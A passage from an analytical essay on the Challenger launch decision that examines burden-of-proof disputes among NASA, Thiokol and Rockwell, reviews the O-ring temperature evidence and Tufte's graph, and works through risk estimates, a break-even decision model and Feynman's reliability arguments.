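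The disagreement is easier to understand as a dispute about whether the cold had reopened a settled question. *The Challenger Accident* reports that Marshall's managers wanted hard data before they would overturn a rationale in place since the second shuttle flight and ask their superiors for a delay. For them, the reviews had already met the burden of proof for launching, and anyone with a new objection had to make a case for it. Thiokol's engineers thought the earlier approval did not cover temperatures so far outside previous experience, so anyone who wanted to launch at 29°F had to justify it again. Neither side seems to have put the disagreement in these terms, and they spent the evening discussing the blow-by on two earlier flights.

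### What the Rogers Commission found about the O-ring decision

The Rogers Commission's four findings on how NASA and Thiokol handled the O-ring concerns do not mention the burden of proof, so they do not endorse Lund's account. The Commission did print his testimony and Boisjoly's at length, and it severely criticized the launch decision, calling it flawed.

- The decision-making process had a serious flaw. A well-managed system would have flagged the growing doubts about the joint, and the launch might well not have taken place when it did if the reviews had clearly stated the views of most of Thiokol's engineers and at least some of Marshall's.
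- Managers had waived launch constraints, apparently at the expense of safety, and no system forced every level of management to consider the constraints or the waivers. (A launch constraint stops flights until somebody fixes a problem or shows that it is safe to fly with it.)
- Marshall's management tended to contain potentially serious problems and try to solve them internally when it should have passed them up.
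- Thiokol's management reversed its position because Marshall urged it to, and against the advice of its own engineers, "in order to accommodate a major customer."

The last of these comes closest to Lund's complaint, but it concerns motive and influence, and a contractor can give in to please a customer whichever side has the burden of proof. *The Challenger Accident* adds a commercial motive that it says the commission overlooked. On 26 December 1985 NASA announced the rules under which other companies could bid to supply booster motors, which threatened Thiokol's monopoly, and Thiokol was negotiating with NASA in January. Thiokol's managers therefore had a reason to please Marshall, though this is not evidence that anyone was thinking about the contract during the caucus. Marshall's managers replied that the existing contract rewarded successful flights and penalized a launch failure,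 so both parties wanted a safe launch.

At least some of the Marshall engineers had concerns about the cold that they never raised on the call. Ben Powers, a motor engineer in Huntsville, told his boss, John McCarty, and the booster program's chief engineer, Jim Smith, that he supported Thiokol completely and that it was too cold to launch. McCarty did not pass this on to Hardy and later said that Powers could have spoken for himself. Powers said that an engineer did not bypass his chain of command. Keith Coates, a former chief engineer for the motor, had raised concerns about the cold before the call, but he did not "lay down on the tracks" because he had no formal responsibility. Hardy had told his senior advisers, "for God's sake, don't let me make a dumb mistake," but he did not poll the engineers. When Reinartz asked for dissenting views at the end, nobody spoke, and he took the silence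 as agreement. In this respect the call did work as if the burden were on those who wanted to stop the launch, since it went ahead unless somebody was willing to object in front of the people who had just argued for it.

### Rockwell and the ice

The commission did say that NASA seemed to have reversed the burden of proof, but it said so about a different warning. On the morning of the launch, people at Rockwell International, which built the orbiter, were worried about ice.

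Launch crews normally protected the pad from freezing by draining its water system. They could not drain it with a launch due within hours, so they left the water running slowly, which nobody had tried before. In the strong winds and freezing temperatures, the water formed large amounts of ice on the fixed service structure, the tower beside the shuttle. Some of the ice was on the route to the crew's emergency escape baskets. An ice inspection team found the problem at about 2 a.m., and managers and engineers worked on it until the Mission Management Team met at 9 a.m.

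Engineers in Rockwell's shuttle division worried that the main engines might throw loose ice from the launch platform against the orbiter and damage its heat-resistant tiles. They also worried that aspiration, the inrush of air when the boosters ignited, might drag more ice towards the vehicle. Rockwell had never launched in such conditions. At 8:45 a.m. Florida time, the division's head, Rocco Petrone, told his managers at Kennedy by telephone from Downey, California, that Rockwell could not recommend launching. By his account, he asked them to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell felt it was "not safe to launch."

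Fifteen minutes later the message had become less definite. Robert Glaysher, the Rockwell vice president who gave the company's position at the meeting, testified that he first said Rockwell "could not 100 percent assure that it is safe to fly" and quickly changed this to "Rockwell cannot assure that it is safe to fly." The correction made the statement firmer, since no one can guarantee that a rocket is completely safe. His colleague Martin Cioffoletti reported that falling ice would travel only about halfway to the shuttle. But he also said Rockwell could not predict what the ice on the platform would do at ignition and lacked enough data on aspiration. He thought this made it clear that Rockwell was "not giving a positive indication that we were for the launch."

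NASA's managers heard it differently. Horace Lamberth, the director of shuttle engineering at Kennedy, remembered the words "we can't give you 100 percent assurance" and said they did not sound like Rockwell's normal way of objecting to a launch. Aldrich recalled Glaysher saying that he did not disagree with NASA's analysis but would not give an unqualified go, because the ice was a new condition that added a small risk nobody could quantify. Aldrich said Glaysher "did not ask or insist that we not launch." The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* quotes Aldrich as testifying that Rockwell had intended to raise a concern with him but "did not intend to ask me not to launch."

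John Peller, Rockwell's vice president of engineering, gave the clearest explanation of the misunderstanding. Tom Moser, the director of engineering at Johnson, had telephoned to ask whether he thought safety-critical damage was likely. Peller replied that it was probably unlikely but that he could not prove it would not happen. He told the commission's investigators that he had never said "no-go", only that Rockwell "cannot prove it is safe," and that NASA normally asked the company for such proof. He also called it a strange case that was unlike those Rockwell normally dealt with.

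Glaysher's statement was a refusal if Rockwell had to show that launching was safe, because he had said the company could not give that assurance. If Rockwell instead had to show that launching was unsafe, the statement was only a caveat and the launch could go ahead. Petrone and Cioffoletti assumed that withholding approval was enough to stop the launch, while Lamberth and Aldrich were waiting for an objection. General Kutyna complained at the hearing that in his experience a launch conference asked each party "go or no-go," and that "maybe" was not an answer. He asked Petrone whether anyone had put that question to Rockwell. Petrone, who had been in California, could not say, but he confirmed that Rockwell had advised that it was unsafe to fly. Asking Glaysher for a yes or no might have removed the ambiguity.

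Aldrich had more to go on than Rockwell's uncertainty. Lamberth's engineers had calculated that ice falling from the tower would miss the orbiter in both the current 10-knot wind and a 15-knot wind. A team in Houston agreed, and its representative, the orbiter project manager Richard Colonna, added that if the calculations were badly wrong, only the lightest ice would reach the orbiter, and it would strike at a shallow angle. Lamberth and Colonna also did not expect rebounding ice to be a problem, and they and Moser recommended launching. NASA therefore had an affirmative case that falling and rebounding ice would not endanger the orbiter. But in his account of the meeting, Aldrich did not mention any analysis of aspiration, which Cioffoletti had called an unknown. NASA seems to have launched without anyone showing that it was safe on that point.

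The Rogers Commission criticized both Rockwell and NASA. It found Rockwell's recommendation ambiguous and, like Aldrich, had difficulty concluding that Rockwell had recommended against launching. It noted that Rockwell raised no further objection after the meeting, although managers had asked everyone to contact Aldrich or Moore with objections about the weather. But it doubted that NASA's senior managers had given the warning proper consideration. NASA seemed to want a contractor "to prove that it was not safe to launch," the commission wrote, when it should have required proof that launching was safe. The commission called the decision to launch questionable on those grounds, though it determined that the ice did not cause the accident.

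The House Committee on Science and Technology judged the same exchange more favorably to Rockwell, the contractor. Its *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (October 1986) found that Rockwell and the ice team had "properly conveyed their inability to predict" how the ice would behave after ignition. It called Aldrich's decision to launch despite that uncertainty "not a prudent effort to mitigate avoidable risks." In the committee's view, Rockwell had met its responsibility by reporting that it did not know, and Aldrich was responsible for acting on that report.

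The House Committee on Science and Technology thought the Rogers Commission's account of the O-rings put too much weight on communication and procedure. It traced the accident to poor technical decisions over several years by senior people at NASA and Thiokol, who knew about the problems with the joint but did not act decisively to fix them. It also found that the first response of Marshall's managers "caused Thiokol management to discount proper technical concerns and engineering judgment." By this account, Marshall's reaction changed how Thiokol treated its engineers' evidence, but the committee did not find that Marshall demanded proof of failure, and neither did the Rogers Commission in its finding about a major customer.

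### The rule, the standard and the impression

People who say that the burden of proof moved on 27 January may mean that NASA's formal rule changed, that Marshall demanded stronger evidence than usual, or that Thiokol's people felt they had to prove the joint would fail. There is no good evidence that the rule changed. Marshall still wanted a positive recommendation from Thiokol before launching, and Hardy asked for it in writing. The practice of continuing a countdown unless somebody raised a problem was older than the dispute. The House committee did find that Reinartz may have violated the policy on flight readiness reviews, but only for failing to report the call to the Associate Administrator, Moore.

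It is harder to say whether Marshall raised the standard of proof. In an interview quoted by Vaughan, Hardy said that nobody in his right mind would "knowingly accept increased flight risk for a few hours of schedule." By that test, the engineers had only to show that the cold made the flight riskier. Lund was trying to show "absolutely" that the motor would not work, but no witness quoted anyone at Marshall as asking for that. Marshall did apply a double standard. It rejected Thiokol's flight evidence as inconclusive but relied on tests outside a real joint, and the coldest test that Mulloy knew of with the putty and O-ring together had been at 40°F. This does not prove that the standard had risen. For that, one would want an earlier occasion when Thiokol advised against a launch and Marshall accepted weaker evidence. Lund and Boisjoly compared the evening only with reviews at which Thiokol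 had wanted to fly.

The evidence best supports the claim about what Thiokol's people felt. Lund, Boisjoly and McDonald all described having to prove that the motor was not ready, although Mason denied that Marshall's remarks had much affected him, and Russell thought the call resembled an ordinary review. Peller's account of the ice is useful corroboration because he worked for another company on a different problem and had no failed part to explain away. Some of the evidence also predates the accident. In the telefax, Thiokol no longer treated the inconclusive temperature data as a reason to wait, even though Marshall had said that it would not launch over Thiokol's objection. The managers also gave reasons for launching besides the lack of proof.

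## What the cold-weather evidence could and could not show

Thiokol's managers identified a real weakness in the engineers' case when they called the temperature data inconclusive. Nobody on the call could say how likely a joint was to fail at 29°F. The engineers had the soot from two earlier flights, a bench test on the rubber and a few ground firings, and these results did not all agree. After the accident, several people reviewed the complete flight record and found a much clearer link between cold and damage. People still disagree about whether the engineers should have found that link before the launch.

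### Soot, plates and ground firings

The engineers relied most on the two flights that had blow-by in their field joints. According to Robison and colleagues, the soot on 61-A, whose O-rings were at 75°F, was light gray and covered arcs of 30 to 40 degrees, while the soot on 51-C, whose O-rings were at 53°F, was black and covered arcs of 80 and 110 degrees. Darker soot over a longer arc meant that more gas had got past the primary ring. The air had warmed to 64°F by the time 51-C launched, but its O-rings were still colder because the boosters had stood for days in temperatures below 50°F.

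In early 1985, soon after 51-C, Thompson tested how well O-ring rubber springs back at different temperatures. He squeezed an O-ring by 0.040 inches between two flat plates, one with a groove like the booster's. Once everything had reached the chosen temperature, he pulled the plates 0.030 inches apart. At 100°F the ring kept contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F for more than ten minutes, at least five times as long as the boosters burned. The plates took about 0.9 seconds to separate, slightly longer than a real joint took to open, so the rubber had a little more time to spring back than it would in a launch.

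Thompson's plate tests were good evidence that O-rings sprang back more slowly in the cold, but they could not show whether a joint would leak. The plates had no gas behind the ring, whereas in a motor the gas pressure helped push the ring into the gap. If the rubber's own spring had been the only thing sealing the joint, a ring that needed 2.4 seconds to spring back at 75°F should have leaked on nearly every warm flight, but nearly all of those flights had no blow-by in the field joints.

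Thiokol had also fired four test motors in Utah with O-rings at 47 to 50°F, colder than on any flight, and the seals had held. In *Visual and Statistical Thinking*, a chapter of his 1997 book *Visual Explanations*, the data graphics specialist Edward Tufte dismissed these firings as barely better than no evidence because the motors never left the ground. Robison and colleagues reply that the firings were harder on the joints than a launch, because a motor strapped down on its side sagged out of round and bounced, and its joints were under stress for the full two minutes of the burn.

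Both assessments omit a difference between the test motors and the flight motors that came up at the commission's hearings. Arthur Walker, a commissioner, pointed out that workers had smoothed the putty in the test motors before firing them, to remove defects he called "volcanoes." Mulloy agreed, and said that assembling the motors on their sides had caused the defects. Since holes in the putty were a leading explanation for the damage seen in flight, the firings may have left out one of the main hazards. They are still some evidence against the engineers' proposed limit of 53°F, because the seals worked at 47°F.

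The 40°F test Mulloy described to the commission was probably one of these four, since Robison and colleagues list a firing in which the air was 40°F but the O-rings were 48°F. If so, nobody had fired a complete motor with O-rings within 18 degrees of the 29°F that Thiokol forecast for Challenger's.

Marshall's evidence came from colder temperatures but from conditions less like a real launch. In the two tests at 30°F that Mulloy cited, gas pressure on the O-ring rose from zero to 900 pounds per square inch in 600 milliseconds, and the ring sealed. He also told the Rogers Commission about 150 pressure tests on motor case segments, many of which used a harder ring to simulate a cold one, but he said the group did not have those numbers on the night of the launch decision. Robison and colleagues say that the engineers had no experiments in the high twenties or low thirties, which is true of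 motor firings, but Mulloy testified that the group had discussed the 30°F tests on the call. These tests made failure less certain but did not show that a cold ring would seal in a joint that was bending open.

### The flight at 75°F

The engineers had presented their flight evidence as a history of blow-by on two flights, one cold and one at 75°F. Tufte quotes an engineer who summed it up as blow-by "on the hottest motor and on the coldest motor." Anyone who heard this could reasonably conclude that temperature made no difference, so the warm flight damaged the engineers' case.

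The remark was also wrong. Six earlier flights had O-rings at 76 to 81°F, warmer than those on 61-A, which was only the hotter of the two flights whose temperatures appeared on Thiokol's charts. Someone who had seen the temperatures for all 24 flights probably would not have called it the hottest.

Even taken at face value, 61-A could refute only the claim that blow-by happened exclusively in the cold. Thiokol's engineers were claiming that cold made it worse, so Boisjoly's answer that 51-C had much more and blacker soot was relevant. But he was comparing two flights, which could have differed in many other ways, such as how the putty lay in the joint or how tightly the parts fitted.

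Robison and colleagues, who include Boisjoly, also conclude from 61-A that if the primary ring could leak on an ordinary warm day, the crew was depending on the secondary ring at any temperature. By this reasoning, the warm flight was a reason to worry more about Challenger, but equally a reason to stop all shuttle flights. A limit of 53°F would not have solved the problem.

The written record from August 1985 does not show the engineers arguing to NASA that flights should stop until the joint was fixed, though some say they wanted this and lost the argument that month. According to the Rogers Commission, program managers from Thiokol and Marshall told NASA headquarters on 19 August that it was safe to keep flying the existing design if the joints passed certain checks. Some engineers may well have disagreed in private. Ebeling later testified that he had wanted to ship no more motors until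 the problem was fixed, but that he had not told the right people.

As a fallback, the engineers recommended staying within their flight experience, which meant launching at 53°F or above. Tufte calls this limit "a crudely empirical result based on a sample of size one," and it was an odd choice, since the flight at 53°F had come closest to failure. Marshall could fairly ask why 53°F was acceptable and 50°F was not, especially after the ground firings. But the forecast for the O-rings was 29°F, far below any plausible limit, so the weak basis for choosing 53°F did little to support launching.

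### What the engineers did not have

In September 1985 Boisjoly listed the information that the engineers might need to find the cause of the damage, including the air temperature at every launch. Robison and colleagues say that the engineers received none of it, and that on 27 January they knew the O-ring temperatures of only two flights. The engineers had also asked for tests on the putty, which nobody approved, and Boisjoly and Thompson had been seeking measurements of how well the rubber sprang back since October.

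A list of air temperatures would not have been enough, because the O-rings were 11 degrees colder than the air on 51-C but only three degrees colder on 61-A. To work out the O-ring temperatures, the engineers would have needed to know how long each shuttle had stood on the pad and how the weather had changed during that time. The Rogers Commission took its O-ring temperatures from a thermal model, and the sources it cites for the calculations date from March and April 1986. A few engineers probably could not have done this work for 24 flights in one afternoon.

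NASA and Thiokol had a year to study how temperature affected O-ring damage. In February 1985, two and a half weeks after 51-C, Thiokol stated in its analysis for the next flight that low temperature had "enhanced probability of blow-by," and Mulloy presented that analysis to Marshall's shuttle office. Weather records existed for every launch. The Rogers Commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had carefully analyzed damage against temperature, and that both were therefore unprepared to judge a colder launch.

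NASA also disliked this sort of work. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) attributes the disaster partly to the agency's resistance to probabilistic risk analysis, which estimates the chance of an accident from the chances of the separate failures that lead to it. It quotes Will Willoughby, NASA's former head of reliability, as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything." It is not surprising that Boisjoly could not quantify his concern in an organization where few people were expected to.

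### Tufte's scatterplot and the reply to it

Tufte argues that a single graph would have prevented the launch. Thiokol's 13 charts gave temperatures for only two of the 24 earlier flights. None compared damage with temperature across all the flights, and they left out the flights without damage. Tufte tabulated all 24 flights, gave each a severity-weighted index of O-ring damage, and plotted the index against temperature. Every flight below 66°F had some damage, and most of the warmer ones had none. He extended the temperature axis down to 29°F, which left a wide gap between Challenger and the coldest earlier flight.

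The pattern is clear even without the severity index. The table below sorts the flights in Tufte's table by temperature, omitting one whose boosters sank before anyone could inspect the O-rings. "Distress" is the Rogers Commission's term for erosion, blow-by or excessive heating.

| O-ring temperature | Flights inspected | Flights with field-joint distress | Flights with field-joint blow-by |
|---|---|---|---|
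| 53°F | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 57 to 63°F | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 66 to 70°F | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 72 to 81°F | 9 | 1 | 1 |

All four of the coldest flights had distress, compared with three of the other 19. If temperature had no effect and distress occurred on seven of the 23 flights at random, those seven would include all four of the coldest only about once in 250 tries. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence because the cutoff between cold and warm was chosen after seeing the results, but chance is still a poor explanation.

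According to Tufte, the discussion on 27 January linked temperature to blow-by on only two flights. Textbooks often say instead that the engineers plotted the seven damaged flights, saw no trend and forgot the undamaged ones. Tufte says that two members of the Rogers Commission's staff drew that plot after the accident. The commission encouraged the textbook version by printing the plot and saying that managers had compared the flights with distress. A University of Waterloo teaching sheet uses the episode to warn students against judging a trend from part of the data. The warning is sound, but the engineers had even less data than the textbooks describe.

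Robison and colleagues argue that Tufte blamed the engineers for failing to plot figures they did not have and had tried to get. This is their best point, and it defeats his charge of incompetence. Tufte treats the complete table as something the chartmakers left out, but nobody had compiled it yet. His criticism is fairer as a complaint about what NASA and Thiokol should have done during 1985.

Robison and colleagues also accuse Tufte of mixing O-ring temperatures, for 51-C and 61-A, with air temperatures for the other flights. They appear to be mistaken. His table has four flights at 63°F or below and 20 at 66°F or above, the same split that the Rogers Commission gives for calculated O-ring temperatures. The commission's findings, as reprinted in the Los Angeles Times (1986), give a different split for air temperature: 21 launches took place at 61°F or warmer, and four of those had O-ring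 distress, as did every colder launch. 51-C seems to be in the warmer group on this measure, which fits its air temperature of 64°F. Cold launches therefore look worse on either measure. The objection has some force only for the 26 to 29°F band that Tufte drew for Challenger, which Robison and colleagues give as the forecast air temperature.

Their remaining objection is that Tufte should have graphed blow-by instead of scoring damage to the rubber, because the engineers were afraid that a cold ring would not seal at all. They are right about the engineers' concern. A ring can still hold if it erodes a little after sealing, but if it never seals, hot gas burns it away much faster and threatens the secondary ring. But their correction would have made the graph less persuasive. Field-joint blow-by had occurred on only two flights, at 53 and 75°F, and none of the three flights at 57, 58 and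 63°F had it. With all the temperatures available, a graph of blow-by alone would have looked much like the comparison that had already failed to convince Marshall.

Their own history of the joint also obscures some of the pattern. They count nine successful launches between the second shuttle flight and August 1984, and describe the later problems as apparently random. But the nine include 41-B and 41-C, which flew with O-rings at 57 and 63°F and make up half of the cold-weather cases. Tufte lists deep erosion on 41-B and signs of heating on 41-C, and the commission records that Thiokol filed a problem report after 41-B.

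Tufte's graph also has weaknesses. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *On the Challenger Disaster* (2017), a set of course notes, points to the small number of flights, the handling of outliers and the step from correlation to cause. The handling of outliers matters most, because 51-C scored 11 on Tufte's damage index, while the other three cold flights scored 4, 4 and 2, and the three warm flights with damage scored 4 each. Four flights support the claim that cold made damage more frequent, but almost all the evidence that it made damage more severe comes from 51-C. The deepest erosion in any field joint, 0.053 inches, had occurred at 70°F.

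Either of two other changes might explain some of the damage on the four cold flights. Thiokol switched to a new putty in the summer of 1983. Beginning with 41-B in February 1984, according to the commission, workers checked joints for leaks at a higher pressure, which could blow holes in the putty and give hot gas a path to the rings. (Robison and colleagues date this change somewhat later.) All four cold flights came after the new putty and, by the commission's dating, after the higher pressure.

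Looking only at the 15 flights from 41-B onward gives a rough check. All four cold flights had distress, compared with two of the 11 warmer ones. By chance alone, all four cold flights would be among the six with distress about one time in 90. The putty and the leak check may have contributed to the distress, but they do not seem to account for the difference between cold and warm flights.

Tufte's boldest claim, quoted from his book by Robison and colleagues, is that with the right graph "no one would have dared" to launch in such cold. A complete record would certainly have helped the engineers. It would have shown the 75°F flight as the one damaged flight among nine at 72°F or above, and NASA would have found it difficult to keep calling the temperature data inconclusive. The University of Wisconsin–Madison notes express more doubt, because a flawed decision process can keep good analysis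 from being heard.

The telefax itself gives another reason to doubt Tufte's claim. Thiokol's managers had already conceded that cold would slow the rings, but they were relying on the joint's tolerance for erosion and on the secondary ring. Tufte's graph would have strengthened the point they had conceded without answering either of their reasons. Every flight on it, including 51-C, had returned safely. His claim is therefore plausible but unproven, and it requires more than a graph of past damage can show.

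### Estimates made after the accident

Anyone using past damage to estimate the chance of losing Challenger had to estimate how often cold would damage the O-rings and how often such damage would cause a disaster. In 1988, a committee of the National Academies attempted this by applying trend analysis and probabilistic risk assessment to the O-ring record from before Challenger, but only to illustrate methods that NASA could use.

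The best-known attempt is *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), by the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley. They used the 23 earlier launches with known results and fitted logistic regressions, which estimate how the probability of an event changes with some other quantity. If p is the probability of distress and t is the temperature, the basic model is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × t

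The ratio p / (1 − p) is the odds of distress, and a negative b means the odds rise as the temperature falls. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley fitted the model both to the number of O-rings with distress on each flight and to the simpler record of whether a flight had any. They found strong statistical evidence of a temperature effect.

Refitting the simpler version to the 23 flights in Tufte's table gives values of about 15.0 for a and about −0.23 for b, so each ten-degree drop multiplies the odds of distress by about ten. The estimated chance of distress is 9 percent at 75°F, 23 percent at 70°F and 94 percent at 53°F. At 31°F, the joint temperature that Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used for Challenger, it is above 99.9 percent.

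That last figure is much less certain than it looks. The earlier flights launched at 53 to 81°F, so 31°F is 22 degrees colder than any of them. The flights cannot show whether the curve keeps the same shape that far down. Even if it does, 23 flights are too few to estimate its slope precisely. A standard 95 percent interval for the chance of distress at 31°F runs from about 48 percent to almost 100 percent. The Rogers Commission had the same difficulty when it called distress almost a certainty below 65°F. All four flights below that temperature had shown distress, but if the true chance had been one in two, this would still have happened about one time in 16.

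Thompson's plate test had shown that the rubber regained contact with the metal much more slowly at 50°F than at 75°F, so engineers had good reason to expect sealing to be worse at 29°F than at 53°F. But the test measured only that contact. It could not show the temperature at which gas pressure would stop making up for the slow rubber, and there had been no flight or full motor firing near that temperature.

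Inferring the risk of disaster from joint distress is harder still. All seven flights with field-joint distress had returned safely, so the flight record alone contains no example of the event the engineers were trying to prevent. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used a probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 31°F as at least 13 percent. They estimated that waiting until the joints were at 60°F would have reduced it to about 2 percent. They also treated the probability at 31°F as uncertain, and the average of the resulting distribution was at least 16 percent.

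The three statisticians based these figures only on data from before the accident, but they already knew which part had failed and that cold had contributed to it. Someone looking for dangers on 27 January would have had to pick out the field joints and their temperature from many other possibilities. The engineers did so correctly, and they deserve more credit for that than for their charts.

As a rough guide, the estimates strongly support the engineers' recommendation. The risk at 31°F was more than six times the risk at 60°F, and a chance of about one in eight of losing the crew is very high by almost any standard. Yet the same estimates imply that Challenger would probably have survived, with odds of up to about seven to one. If its six field joints were equally likely to fail and did so independently, the chance of failure for each was only about 2.3 percent. Even with the complete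 flight record and a statistician's help, Boisjoly could have shown only that the launch was much riskier than earlier ones, not that it would fail.

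## Why the same evidence stops a launch under one rule and not the other

Evidence of a much higher risk can be enough to stop a launch under one rule but not another. A small decision model shows how much the rule matters.

### The break-even risk

Let p be the probability that a launch ends in disaster, C the extra cost of a disaster compared with a successful flight, and d the cost of delay. Launching now has an expected cost of p × C, while waiting costs d. If waiting removes the danger, it is the better choice when:

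p × C > d, or equivalently p > d / C

The ratio d/C is the break-even risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a day's delay is a thousandth as bad as losing the shuttle and its crew. The break-even risk is then 0.1 percent, and anyone who thinks the risk is higher should wait.

Waiting for warmer weather would have removed only part of the risk, so d/C should be compared with that part. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated the risk at at least 13 percent at 31°F and about 2 percent at 60°F. By their estimates, waiting would have removed about 11 percentage points, or 110 times the break-even risk in this example. Launching would have made sense only if the delay cost more than about a ninth as much as losing Challenger.

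Waiting can be the better choice even if the engineers are probably wrong. Suppose waiting reduces the risk by 11 percentage points if they are right and not at all if they are wrong. With a break-even risk of 0.1 percent, waiting is better as long as the chance that they are right is above 0.9 percent. To justify launching on these numbers, Marshall's managers needed to be more than 99 percent sure that the engineers were wrong.

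The answer changes if delay is much more expensive. Mulloy worried that a standing limit of 53°F might keep the shuttle on the ground until April. If that had cost 100 times as much as a day's delay, the break-even risk for the launch would have been 10 percent, and the choice would have been close. But Thiokol's managers were advising on one launch, and the forecast for the next afternoon was 48 to 50°F.

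Robison and colleagues write that "an increased flight risk should be enough to cause pause." This is a sensible reason to stop and think, but as a rule for canceling launches it would ignore the drawbacks of delay and ground the shuttle whenever a slightly safer day was likely. The formula avoids this only if somebody is willing to weigh lives against the schedule. People are understandably reluctant to do that openly, although any launch rule implies some such comparison.

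### Two rules and the range between them

Managers seldom know p, so a launch rule usually depends on what somebody can show. If the burden is on proceeding, NASA might launch only if someone showed that the cold added less than 0.1 percentage points of risk. If the burden is on stopping, with the extreme standard Lund described, NASA would launch unless someone showed that disaster was nearly certain, say more than 95 percent likely. The table compares these illustrative rules with the choice that has the lower expected loss, assuming everyone agrees on the added risk.

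| Added risk from launching now | Lower expected cost | Burden on proceeding | Burden on stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 points | Launch | Launch | Launch |
| 1 point | Wait | Wait | Launch |
| 11 points (31°F compared with 60°F) | Wait | Wait | Launch |
| 50 points | Wait | Wait | Launch |
| 97 points | Wait | Wait | Wait |

If the estimated probability of losing the shuttle is between 0.1 and 95 percent, nobody can meet the burden under either rule, so the launch is stopped under the burden on proceeding and goes ahead under the burden on stopping. The estimate for Challenger, about 11 percent, is 110 times the maximum for permitting a launch under the first rule and less than an eighth of the minimum for preventing one under the second. A threshold of 95 percent would minimize expected cost only if a delay were almost as bad as losing the shuttle, and it is hard to imagine that anyone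 on the call believed this.

The range is this wide because the two rules differ in the standard of proof as well as in who bears the burden. NASA could have made the engineers prove the case for stopping and still asked them to show only that the cold added more than 0.1 points of risk. Under that rule, the later estimate would have stopped the launch if everyone had accepted it.

Requiring proof of safety before a launch can also cause mistakes, since it stops safe launches that nobody can show to be safe. In *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff calls the acceptable level of risk perhaps the most widely sought quantity in managing hazardous technologies, because any technology whose risk fell below that level could continue without further concern. The break-even formula suggests that no single level fits every case, since the limit depends on how much would be lost by waiting.

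### The same choice as a hypothesis test

Statisticians make a similar choice when they pick a null hypothesis, the claim they keep unless the data would be very unlikely if it were true, often with a chance below 5 percent. If the null hypothesis is that a launch is safe enough, wrongly rejecting it causes a false alarm. The 5 percent threshold keeps false alarms rare but doesn't limit missed warnings, which may be common when there are few data. If the null hypothesis is that the launch is not safe enough, the threshold limits missed warnings but not false alarms.

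With few data, a statistician may be unable to reject either hypothesis. Suppose that the acceptable risk of losing the shuttle is 1 percent per flight. All 24 flights before Challenger's last one returned. At a risk of exactly 1 percent, the chance of 24 straight successes is 79 percent, so the record rules out neither a risk of 1 percent or more nor a risk of 1 percent or less. Given the same 24 flights, a manager who presumes danger would therefore not launch, while a manager who presumes safety would.

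A manager who presumes safety might keep that presumption even after a disaster. If the risk of losing a shuttle is 1 percent per flight, the chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is 22 percent. On a simple count of losses, Challenger's destruction on the 25th flight would therefore not have refuted the claim that the risk was 1 percent or less. Refuting it at the usual 5 percent significance level would have taken a second loss.

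Failing to reject a hypothesis does not show that it is true, but people often act as if it does. The philosopher Mayo (1985) discusses a similar ambiguity in drug regulation. An advisory committee to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had weighed the possible hazards of some drugs against their value and judged the drugs "safe within the intent of legislation." This led to a dispute over whether "no proof of unsafety" meant that researchers had looked hard and found little danger, or that they had too little data to find any.

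### What 24 successful flights could show

If all flights have the same risk p and are independent of one another, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest risk that is still compatible with the record at 95 percent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The record of 24 safe flights excluded only risks of disaster above about 12 percent per flight. A shuttle with a 2 percent risk on every flight would complete 24 flights safely about 62 percent of the time.

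NASA declared the shuttle "operational" after only four flights, and the Rogers Commission said the term wrongly suggested airline-like routine. At 95 percent confidence, four successes rule out only a risk of loss above 53 percent per flight. Ruling out a risk above 1 percent takes 299 flights without a loss, and ruling out one above 0.1 percent takes about 3,000. If NASA had been required to show that the shuttle was safe before launching, the flight record alone would not have been enough. NASA would also have needed other evidence, such as tests of parts and a sound understanding of how they fail.

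However, the shuttle's flights were not identical, and the most important difference here is temperature. Only one of the 24 flights had O-rings as cold as 53°F, and a single success rules out only risks above 95 percent. No shuttle had flown with its O-rings near 29°F, so the earlier successes could not rule out any level of risk at that temperature. Nor do 24 safe flights in warmer weather contradict an estimated risk of 13 percent at 31°F.

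### Feynman on past success

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report, Feynman reported that estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and management gave the very low ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

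The 24 successful flights could do little to settle this. Their chance of all succeeding was 79 percent if the engineers were right and almost 100 percent if management was right, so they raised the odds in favor of management's figure by a factor of only about 1.3. Someone who started out thinking the engineers' figure was ten times as likely as management's would still have thought it nearly eight times as likely after 24 successful flights.

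Feynman looked at the record of other rockets. Louis Ullian, a range safety officer, had studied nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets and counted 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for a mature design, and that special care with parts and inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100. The shuttle had two boosters, so a failure rate of 1 in 100 for each would have made the risk per flight about 2 percent. At that rate, 24 straight successes would have been unsurprising.

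NASA officials objected that the rockets in Ullian's data carried no crew. For a crewed vehicle, they wrote in 1985, the probability of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. He also noticed that they rejected the historical failure rate but cited NASA's history of success to support their own figure. They could reasonably expect a crewed rocket to be more reliable, but Feynman had already allowed for extra care.

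The contrast between engineers and managers is less clear for the shuttle's main engines, because the engineers also disagreed with each other. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, while Marshall's engineers said 1 in 300 and NASA management said 1 in 100,000. An independent engineer who advised NASA thought it was 1 or 2 in 100. Marshall's estimate was more than 30 times Rocketdyne's. Feynman's own estimate for the whole shuttle, "of the order of a percent," was rough, and he said it was difficult to be more accurate.

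Feynman's main objection was to counting flights with damaged O-rings as successes. The designers had not expected hot gas to erode the rings or get past them, so he considered the damage a warning that nobody fully understood the joint. If the risk had been tiny, he argued, NASA would have seen only perfect flights. He compared NASA's reliance on the survival of earlier flights to taking comfort from the first shot in Russian roulette.

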